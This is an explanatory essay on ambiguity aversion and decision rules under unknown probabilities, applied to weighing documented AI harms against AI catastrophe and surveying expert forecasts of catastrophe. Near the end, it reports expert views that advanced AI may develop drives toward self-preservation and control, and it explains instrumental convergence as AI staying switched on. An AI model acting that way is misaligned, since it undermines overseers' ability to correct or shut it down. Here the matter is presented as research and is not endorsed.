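# Ambiguity aversion and the choice between known AI harms and AI catastrophe of unknown probability

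## Known and unknown probabilities in the dispute over AI risks

Ambiguity aversion is a preference, other things equal, for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Economists and decision theorists have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly by asking people to bet on the colours of balls in urns. Outside the laboratory, governments, companies and donors often have to choose between a problem with good statistics and one with hardly any, and AI presents them with that choice. Discrimination by software in housing or health care already happens, and researchers can count cases. A catastrophe in which AI kills most people has never happened, so researchers cannot estimate its probability from past cases. Some people conclude that the documented harms should come first, others that the catastrophe should. Oddly, both camps can appeal to a dislike of unknown probabilities.

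### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. One contains exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also contains only red and black balls, but the number of red balls is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100. Someone draws a ball at random, and a bet on the right colour pays $100.

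Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. Then comes the choice of urn. For a bet on red, most people prefer the urn with the known mix. For a bet on black, most people prefer the known urn again. Each answer looks harmless by itself, but no single probability fits both. Call p the probability that a person assigns to red in the unknown urn, so that black has probability 1 − p:

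1. Preferring the known urn for red means that 1/2 > p.
2. Preferring the known urn for black means that 1/2 > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/2.
3. No number is both smaller and larger than 1/2.

A minority of people prefer the unknown urn for both colours. This leads to the reverse contradiction, because their choices imply that the probabilities of red and black in that urn add up to more than one. Suspecting that somebody has rigged the unknown urn doesn't justify avoiding it for both colours either. As long as nobody changes the balls between questions, an urn rigged against red is rigged in favour of black, so a suspicious person should want to bet on black there.

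The preference is fairly robust. Many people stayed with the known urn even when Ellsberg made its mix slightly unfavourable, 49 to 51, giving up a little of their chance of winning to avoid the unknown urn. Seeing a sample of one red ball and one black from the unknown urn made them somewhat less reluctant to use it but did not change the pattern. One condition of this result is that Ellsberg himself chose the colour in each question. A person free to choose could toss a coin for the colour, and the unknown urn would then offer an even chance of winning whatever its contents.

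### One urn, three colours

Ellsberg aimed these examples at a theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as though she had given every event a probability and then picked the option with the highest expected utility (the worth of each outcome to her, multiplied by its probability and added up). One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two bets not depend on events in which both pay the same. The two-urn answers break at least one of the axioms, though there is some room for argument about which. A second example tests the sure-thing principle directly.

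A single urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. There are four bets:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

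People most often choose I over II, and IV over III. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice implies r > b, while the second implies b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. So again, no set of probabilities is consistent with both choices.

These choices violate the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Changing that shared payment to $100 turns them into bets III and IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. The last column of the table suggests that so many people switch to IV because they prefer the bet with known odds in both choices. Adding a prize for yellow makes the chance of winning unknown for the bet on red and known for the bet on black.

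Ellsberg collected his answers informally, from colleagues and seminar audiences, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, but laboratory experiments from the mid-1960s onward found it repeatedly. He was more interested in whether reasonable people would keep their answers after seeing the contradiction. Some, like the economist Paul Samuelson, never broke the axioms. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, broke them and felt guilty. Others broke them cheerfully, and a number of people who had believed in the axioms, including Savage himself, decided on reflection that they would rather keep their choices. These reactions make it hard to dismiss the choices as careless errors, but they don't prove that the choices are wise. Ellsberg left that question open, while admitting that he made the same choices.

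### Risk, ambiguity and two kinds of aversion

Decision theorists call uncertainty *risk* when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and *ambiguity* when they are unknown or known only within a range. The 50–50 urn is a case of risk, and the other urn is a case of ambiguity. People ordinarily use "risk" for any danger, and much of what they call AI risk is ambiguity by the stricter definition.

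Ellsberg described ambiguity as depending on the amount, type, reliability and agreement of the information a person has. A question can therefore be very ambiguous even when there is a lot of evidence, if that evidence conflicts. He expected ambiguity to be high for the results of research and development and the performance of a new president, among other cases. AI catastrophe also seems highly ambiguous, both because direct evidence is scarce and because experts' estimates differ widely.

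The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction before Ellsberg did. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure, as an insurer does by grouping many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group. He thought the difference would often disappear in practice. Knight wrote that a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances were equal, but Ellsberg's respondents did not feel they had to.

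John Maynard Keynes made a related distinction in the same year, between the probability of a conclusion and the "weight" of the evidence behind it. He too compared an urn containing black and white balls in equal proportions with one whose proportions are unknown. He argued that the probability of drawing a white ball is one half in each case, but that the judgment carries more weight when the proportions are known. Keynes was unsure whether weight had much practical significance.

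*Ambiguity aversion* is the preference for known probabilities that most of Ellsberg's respondents showed. It differs from *risk aversion*, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with known probabilities and the same expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). A person can have either trait without the other. A ticket that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from the known urn has an expected value of $50. Anna will pay up to $50 for it, so she is not risk-averse. She will pay only $40 for the same ticket on the unknown urn, whichever colour it pays on, so she is ambiguity-averse. Karl will pay only $40 for a ticket on either urn, so he is risk-averse but not ambiguity-averse.

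The difference between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion matters in arguments about AI. A person can want strong protection against a catastrophe because so much is at stake or because she is risk-averse, and neither reason requires an opinion about unknown probabilities.

### The dispute over AI harms

The dispute between those who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about extinction became very public in the spring of 2023. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that in March more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, organised the letter. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical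 of large language models, but the paper's authors rejected the campaign.

Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), makes the case for focusing on documented harms briefly and well. It was published by DAIR, the research institute that one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They called the harms of AI "real and present", traced them to people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Another of the authors, Margaret Mitchell, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

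Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement from the other camp. The statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Goudarzi put the total number of signatories at more than 350. The statement did not estimate the probability of extinction or ask anyone to neglect present harms. Its argument relied on the comparison with nuclear war, an outcome so bad that a society should work to prevent it without waiting for a track record.

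Critics objected that warnings about AI extinction changed the subject from existing harms. An essay in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software, and called these the real threat, as opposed to an imagined power to wipe out humanity. Ambiguity aversion is relevant only to critics who think nobody can say what the probability of extinction is. Critics who regard AI extinction as fantasy put the probability at roughly zero, so they do not consider it unknown.

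AlgorithmWatch's more recent *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper written no earlier than August 2025, is mostly of the latter kind. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group active in Germany and Switzerland, says that it takes long-term dangers seriously but objects to weighing them by expected value. It argues that expected-value reasoning works best with frequencies from repeated trials such as coin flips, whereas the probabilities in the AI debate are experts' personal judgments about something without precedent. When even a 1% chance of catastrophe is multiplied by an almost endless line of future generations, the result outweighs any harm confined to the present. The group thinks that this makes a guess look like a measurement, and that the guess then determines where attention and money go. It points to $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed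 to AI safety research.

AlgorithmWatch seems right about the state of the evidence, and its point is close to Knight's, since there is no group of similar cases to count. It is less clear what this implies for priorities. Savage built his theory for personal judgments of probability, so being a judgment does not disqualify a number. And an unknown probability may be higher than the experts' figure as well as lower. AlgorithmWatch also argues that violations of human rights might erode democracy, that weakened democracies might fail to coordinate, and that societies that cannot coordinate might be unable to deal with threats to their existence. If so, some documented harms carry their own risk of catastrophe, also of unknown probability, and the usual division between the two does not fully hold.

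Those who put catastrophe first can reply that a society that waits for good statistics on some challenges may get them too late. In a 2025 essay that AlgorithmWatch quotes and criticises, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI far more capable than people to help with many problems. But they think some challenges will arrive before that help does, so work on certain solutions has to start well in advance.

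Some people reject the choice between addressing known AI harms and preventing an uncertain catastrophe. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* (2023) quoted Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, relaying a policy working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". Few people on either side would deny that outright, but it does not help someone with a fixed budget decide where to spend the next million dollars.

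### Which way the aversion points

Ellsberg's bets seem at first to favour work on documented harms. Suppose a donor can spend money on reducing wrongful arrests, with fairly good evidence of how many the money will prevent, or on reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe by an amount nobody can state. The first option resembles the urn with known proportions, and the second resembles the urn with unknown proportions. Ellsberg proposed a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst expectation that still seems reasonable. He wrote that such a rule will often favour familiar strategies over innovations with ambiguous consequences, "perhaps even at high risk", and added that confidence in the familiar course can be self-deceptive, because it may come from ignoring treacherous possibilities.

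But the urn examples offer prizes that people can decline, whereas a catastrophe is a loss they may not be able to opt out of risking. Suppose Anna has to draw a ball and will lose $100 if it is black. If she draws from the known urn, her expected loss is $50, and she will pay up to $50 to avoid drawing. If she draws from the unknown urn, and her aversion to unknown probabilities extends to losses, she will pay more, perhaps $60. Her aversion then makes her willing to spend more on avoiding the ambiguous danger than the familiar one. A world that is building powerful AI arguably already has to make such a draw, and a donor who spends the whole budget on preventing wrongful arrests is still exposed to it.

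Ambiguity aversion gives a donor a reason to avoid a remedy whose effect is ambiguous, but also a reason to pay to remove an ambiguous danger. Work against AI catastrophe may well fit both descriptions.

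## Decision rules for unknown probabilities, applied to one AI budget

A donor who dislikes unknown probabilities has to put numbers into a decision rule to find out whether that dislike favours, on balance, work against AI catastrophe. Economists have proposed many rules, including some that minimise regret and others that leave certain options unranked. Four are enough for most of the argument about AI: expected value, the maxmin rule, the α-maxmin rule and the smooth model.

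To exclude risk aversion, this section assumes that people value money and other goods in proportion to their quantity, so that 20 units are exactly twice as good as 10. The published versions of the rules use utilities instead, which can also represent risk aversion.

### Expected value

Someone who maximises expected value gives each possible state of the world a single probability, multiplies it by what an option yields in that state, and adds up the results:

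EV(a) = p(s₁)·v(a, s₁) + p(s₂)·v(a, s₂) + …

Here a is an option, s₁ and s₂ are states of the world, and v(a, s₁) is what the option yields if s₁ is true.

This rule cannot produce the popular answers to Ellsberg's two-urn problem, because no single probability of red fits them. One half is still a natural choice for the urn, since the information about red and black is symmetrical. Few real problems are like this. In their survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) imagined a 70-year-old smoker called John and looked up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five websites. Two gave 25%, and the others gave 27%, 50% and 53%. The highest estimate was about twice the lowest, even though medicine has plenty of similar cases to count. For wars or market crashes, Gilboa and Marinacci argue, we usually know too much to treat the possibilities as equally likely and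 too little to settle on one probability.

The other three rules therefore start from a set of priors, C, which contains every probability assignment the decision-maker considers reasonable. John's set might run from 25% to 53%.

### The maxmin rule

A person who follows the maxmin rule works out the expected value of each option under every prior in the set, keeps only the lowest figure, and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest:

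V(a) = the minimum of E_p(a) over all p in C

E_p(a) is the expected value of option a if p is the right prior. Leonid Hurwicz suggested a rule of this type in 1951. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which axioms lead to it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the standard independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers option a to option b must keep that preference when a coin toss may replace either option with the same third option. They required this only when the third option is free of ambiguity. They then added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a person who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. This is attractive because mixing can remove ambiguity, as when tossing a coin to choose a colour in the unknown urn turns two ambiguous bets into one with an even chance of winning. Anyone who satisfies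 these axioms, together with some ordinary ones such as transitivity, acts as though she had a set of priors and followed the maxmin rule.

Anna would pay $50 for a ticket on the known urn but only $40 for one on the unknown urn. Maxmin accounts for her prices if she thinks the unknown urn could reasonably hold anything from 40 to 60 red balls. When she bets on red, the least favourable prior has 40 red balls, so the ticket is worth $40. When she bets on black, the least favourable prior has 60, so the ticket is again worth $40. Her prices would contradict each other if she used a single probability, but she uses a different prior for each bet. Maxmin also explains why she would pay $60 to avoid losing $100 on a black ball, since the worst case is then 60 black balls.

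The three-colour urn works the same way. If Anna allows every possible mix of black and yellow, her worst-case values are:

- $33 for the bet on red and $0 for the bet on black, so she prefers red;
- $33 for the bet on red or yellow and $67 for the bet on black or yellow, so she prefers black or yellow.

These are the answers that people most often give.

Maxmin can be very severe, though. If Anna considered every mix from 0 to 100 red balls possible in the unknown urn, she would pay nothing for a ticket on it.

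### The α-maxmin rule

The α-maxmin rule softens this by taking the best case into account as well:

V(a) = α·(lowest E_p(a)) + (1 − α)·(highest E_p(a))

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 only the best case counts. Some philosophers, including Buchak (2023) in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, use α for the weight on the best case instead.

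Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, derived the rule from axioms and treated α as an index of ambiguity aversion. Of two people with the same set of priors, the one with the higher α is more averse, so maxmin is the most extreme aversion possible for a given set. An experiment described at the start of the paper suggests that most people are less extreme, though the paper doesn't use it to make that point. For a prize of $100, ninety pedestrians in Berkeley would pay an average of about $41 for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and about $25 for matching bets on Istanbul, so they valued bets on the unfamiliar city much less but still above zero.

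In the unknown urn, with every mix allowed, a ticket is worth 100(1 − α) dollars on either colour, so Anna would pay $40 if her α were 0.6. In the three-colour urn, the popular pair of answers appears whenever α is above one half. The bet on black, for example, is worth 67(1 − α) dollars, which is less than the $33 for red only if α is above one half.

Anna's $40 now has two explanations. She may have a narrow set of priors and look only at the worst of them, or she may have the widest possible set and be moderately pessimistic. We can't tell from her prices for these tickets which is right.

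### The smooth model

Both maxmin and α-maxmin ignore everything between the extremes. If a hundred experts put a probability at 2% and one puts it at 19%, a person who admits both figures to her set will value her options just as she would if the numbers of experts were the other way round. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses the whole set:

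V(a) = the sum over all p in C of μ(p)·φ(E_p(a))

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the option's expected value under each prior.
2. Transform each of these values with φ, an increasing function. For an ambiguity-averse person its curve flattens as it rises, so a fall in expected value hurts her more than an equal gain helps.
3. Average the results, weighting each prior by μ, the probability that it is the right one.

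Suppose Anna thinks the unknown urn has either 25 or 75 red balls, with equal probability. A ticket on red then has an expected value of $25 or $75. If φ is the square root, the transformed values are 5 and 8.66, which average 6.83. The square root of 46.65 is also 6.83, so she will pay up to $46.65 for a ticket on either red or black. The known urn has only one prior, so a ticket there is still worth $50 to her. If φ were a straight line, she would pay up to $50 for a ticket on either urn, like anyone who maximises expected value.

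Treating a probability of a probability differently from any other probability can be reasonable, though it may seem odd. In an earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) described someone who guesses there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. This guess is much less solid than knowing that a lottery ticket has a 20% chance of winning, so the person may well want to be more careful with it.

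They also objected that maxmin doesn't separate a person's information from her attitude toward ambiguity. A wide set of priors can mean that she knows little, that she is very cautious, or both, which is much the same problem as with Anna's $40. The smooth model represents her beliefs with μ and her attitude toward not knowing more with φ. As the aversion in φ grows without limit, her choices approach those of maxmin.

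This rule requires someone to supply μ, but a person who can't say how probable a catastrophe is may find it no easier to say how probable each estimate is. Klibanoff and colleagues also built their model on bets about which prior is right, and nobody could settle such a bet in the case of human extinction. They answered that a bet on some observable event, such as which expert turns out to be best informed, could be used instead. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the same formula from choices between ordinary options. It gives special attention to people who believe that data could reveal the true probability, which seems hard to believe about an event that can happen only once.

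### A budget with two programmes

The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration. A donor can fund one of two programmes that cost the same.

- An AI catastrophe would cost L = 10,000 units of good.
- Its probability p is somewhere between 1% and 19%. The midpoint is 10%.
- The catastrophe programme cuts p by a known share, f = 2%. If p is 10%, it falls to 9.8%.
- The known-harms programme does k units of good for certain, whether or not a catastrophe happens.

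The catastrophe programme is worth f·p·L, which is 2 units if p is 1%, 20 units if p is 10%, and 38 units if p is 19%.

The loss L is far too small to represent the death of most people, and the share f is far too large for what one donor could achieve. But f and L affect f·p·L only through their product, so making L a million times larger and f a million times smaller would leave these values unchanged. Treating f as known is a bigger simplification, because the effect of such work may be even less certain than the danger.

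A donor who maximises expected value and uses the midpoint values the catastrophe programme at 20 units. She funds it if k = 15, but funds the known-harms programme if k = 25. A donor who thinks in orders of magnitude might instead use the geometric mean of 1% and 19%, about 4.4%. The catastrophe programme would then be worth fewer than 9 units, and she would fund the known-harms programme even if k = 15.

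### Total value and the difference made

The donor must decide what to measure before she can apply maxmin. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes aversion to ambiguity in the total value of the world from aversion to ambiguity in the difference one makes compared with doing nothing. Which of the two a benevolent person could have is an ethical question, but the arithmetic alone shows how much the answer matters.

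Take total value first, and count a world without a catastrophe as zero. The expected total for each option is:

| Option | If p = 1% | If p = 10% | If p = 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund nothing | −100 | −1,000 | −1,900 |
| Catastrophe programme | −98 | −980 | −1,862 |
| Known-harms programme, k = 25 | −75 | −975 | −1,875 |

The least favourable prior is p = 19% for every option, because a higher probability of catastrophe lowers the expected total whichever option is chosen. Under that prior, the catastrophe programme improves the total from −1,900 to −1,862, so its value under maxmin over total value is 38 units. It therefore beats the known-harms programme at k = 25, although it loses at the midpoint probability.

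Subtracting the first row from the others gives the difference the donor makes. For the known-harms programme, this is 25 in every column. For the catastrophe programme, it is 2, 20 or 38. The catastrophe programme's worst case is p = 1%, where there was hardly any danger to reduce, so its value under maxmin over the difference made is 2 units.

| Rule | Value of the catastrophe programme | Choice if k = 15 | Choice if k = 25 |
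|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 20 | Catastrophe | Known harms |
| Maxmin over total value | 38 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Maxmin over the difference made | 2 | Known harms | Known harms |

With k = 15, ambiguity aversion over the difference made reverses the choice that expected value recommends, and with k = 25, ambiguity aversion over total value reverses it. The rules agree only when k is below 2 or above 38.

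Expected value gives 20 on either measure because, as Buchak explains, a person who maximises expected value can replace an uncertain background with its average and lose nothing, which other rules don't allow. Under maxmin, subtracting the background can change which prior is the worst, and here it moves the worst case from one end of the range to the other.

Maxmin also makes the donor depend heavily on a single estimate. When she applies it to total value, only the highest probability in her set matters, so adding 30% to the set would raise the catastrophe programme's value from 38 units to 60. When she applies it to the difference made, only the lowest probability matters, and adding 0.1% would cut the programme's value from 2 units to 0.2.

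### Milder aversion

With the α-maxmin rule the donor can be less extreme. Over total value, the worst case is again p = 19% and the best case is p = 1%:

1. Funding nothing is worth −1,900α − 100(1 − α).
2. The catastrophe programme is worth −1,862α − 98(1 − α).
3. The improvement is 38α + 2(1 − α), which simplifies to 2 + 36α.

The known-harms programme improves the total by k whatever α is, so the donor funds the catastrophe programme if 2 + 36α is greater than k. This requires α to be above 13/36 (about 0.36) when k = 15, and above 23/36 (about 0.64) when k = 25.

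At α = 0.5 the improvement is 20 units, the same as expected value at the midpoint. A donor with an α of 0.6 is averse to ambiguity and credits the catastrophe programme with 23.6 units, but this is still less than 25, so her aversion doesn't change what she funds. If the rule is applied to the difference made, the improvement is instead 38 − 36α, and the thresholds swap. With k = 15, she then switches to known harms only once α is above 0.64.

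For the smooth model, suppose the donor thinks that p is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability, and compares the catastrophe programme with a sure gain of 20 units. Both give an average total of −980. The expected total is either −98 or −1,862 with the programme, and either −80 or −1,880 with the sure gain. Any ambiguity-averse donor prefers the programme's narrower spread, so if she evaluates total value, the programme is worth more than 20 units to her. It can't be worth more than 38, because a sure gain of 38 units would be at least as good whichever value p takes. If she evaluates the difference made instead, the sure gain has no spread, and by the same reasoning the programme is worth between 2 and 20 units. The smooth model's valuation therefore always lies between those of expected value and maxmin here.

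How far it moves depends on φ. One convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−λx), where λ measures the strength of the aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues showed that with this function the aversion stays the same when every expected value rises by an equal amount. The catastrophe programme is then worth the following sure gains, with λ = 0 standing for expected value:

| Strength of aversion, λ | Over total value | Over the difference made |
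|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.0002 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.001 | 32.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 38.0 | 18.4 |
| 0.05 | 38.0 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 38.0 | 2.7 |

In the total-value column, a λ of about 0.0003 is enough to reverse the choice at k = 25. In the difference-made column, reversing the choice at k = 15 takes a λ of about 0.033, roughly a hundred times as much, because the donor's uncertainty about the state of the world spans 1,800 units, while her uncertainty about her own contribution spans only 36. A larger L and a smaller f would widen the gap. This asymmetry doesn't arise under maxmin or α-maxmin, and a donor could avoid it by being much more sensitive to ambiguity about her own contribution than about the world.

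### What the fixed share assumes

The choice also depends heavily on the assumption that the catastrophe programme removes a fixed share of the danger, and so helps most when the danger is greatest. If it instead cut p by 0.2 percentage points whatever p was, it would be worth 20 units under every prior, and therefore under all the rules, so ambiguity aversion about p would not affect the choice.

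In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) applied the smooth model to this kind of prevention, which lowers the probability of a loss by the same amount in every scenario, and found that ambiguity aversion can even reduce what a person will pay for it. An ambiguity-averse person behaves as though the loss were more probable than her average estimate. That does not make a fixed cut in its probability more valuable, but she expects to be poor more often, and if she is also risk-averse, spending money hurts more when she is poor. This does not affect the donor in the budget example, because a unit is worth the same to her in any world. They also found that ambiguity aversion always raised what people would pay to remove a risk completely, which takes away more probability the higher the probability was.

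## How far apart estimates of AI catastrophe are

The budget example used probabilities of AI catastrophe from 1% to 19%, but real estimates go much further in both directions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two AI researchers at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Two outliers don't show how ambiguous the probability is, but careful surveys of larger groups also produced answers that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

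### The 2022 tournament and the survey of researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the most elaborate of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of short-range predictions, mostly about geopolitics. They argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

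Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the death of over 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
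| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates also varied widely within each group. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more, and another quarter gave estimates too close to zero to read off the graph.

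The two groups agreed more about how to divide money than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw work on AI as underfunded.

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Those who chose to respond may not have been typical of the field.

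### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now questions a standing group every month or so. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the panel turned to catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe these probabilities:

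- 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant;
- 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates, if progress by 2030 is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

To get a single probability from these figures, readers have to supply the chance of each scenario. The closest figure the panel has given is 23% for rapid progress, from 2025. But the experts were predicting what share of the panel would call progress rapid in 2030, which isn't the same as the chance that it will be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

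Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a study that questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. According to a summary of the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, they saw a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. That is far higher than the panel's 1% or less by 2030, but the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic.

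Estimates also depend on who is asked. In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate after the event was 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question assumed that nobody would impede AI development, and people who attend such an event are not a random sample.

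### Whether discussion or evidence narrowed the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument in the 2022 tournament did not change either side's views much, despite incentives to persuade. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they would not face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

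The Forecasting Research Institute ran another study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for nearer-term events that would change their minds, but learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would probably narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Part of the dispute is about timing, because the groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being.

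In the budget example, the catastrophe programme is worth 200 units multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. It is therefore worth 0.24 units using the sceptics' figure and 40 units using the concerned group's. The example's range of 1% to 19% has about the right upper end, but its lower end is much too high.

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. The experts were less wrong about AI, which is some reason to trust them on how capable it will become, but their greater pessimism about what capable AI would do is a separate matter. Across all 38 questions,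 the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views of long-term risk.

In spring 2026, nine months after first answering, 264 experts and superforecasters from the newer panel again rated, on a ten-level scale, the impact they expect AI to have by 2040. Figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) imply that the gap between the two groups' averages shrank from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. Both averages rose, the superforecasters' by more, although 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But the scale measures how much AI will matter, and a person can expect enormous impact without expecting mass death.

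Some of the panel's forecasts are already out of date. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famously hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The panel had made its catastrophe forecasts in June. If its members now think rapid progress is more likely, their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe should rise, even if they still disagree as much about what rapid progress would bring.

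### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

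Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the safety concepts well were more worried on several measures. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

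Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. I think the evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Short readings about AI risk barely changed participants' opinions. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters spent months hearing the arguments and remained unconvinced.

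### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. They think a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory or a record of forecasting skill, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI.

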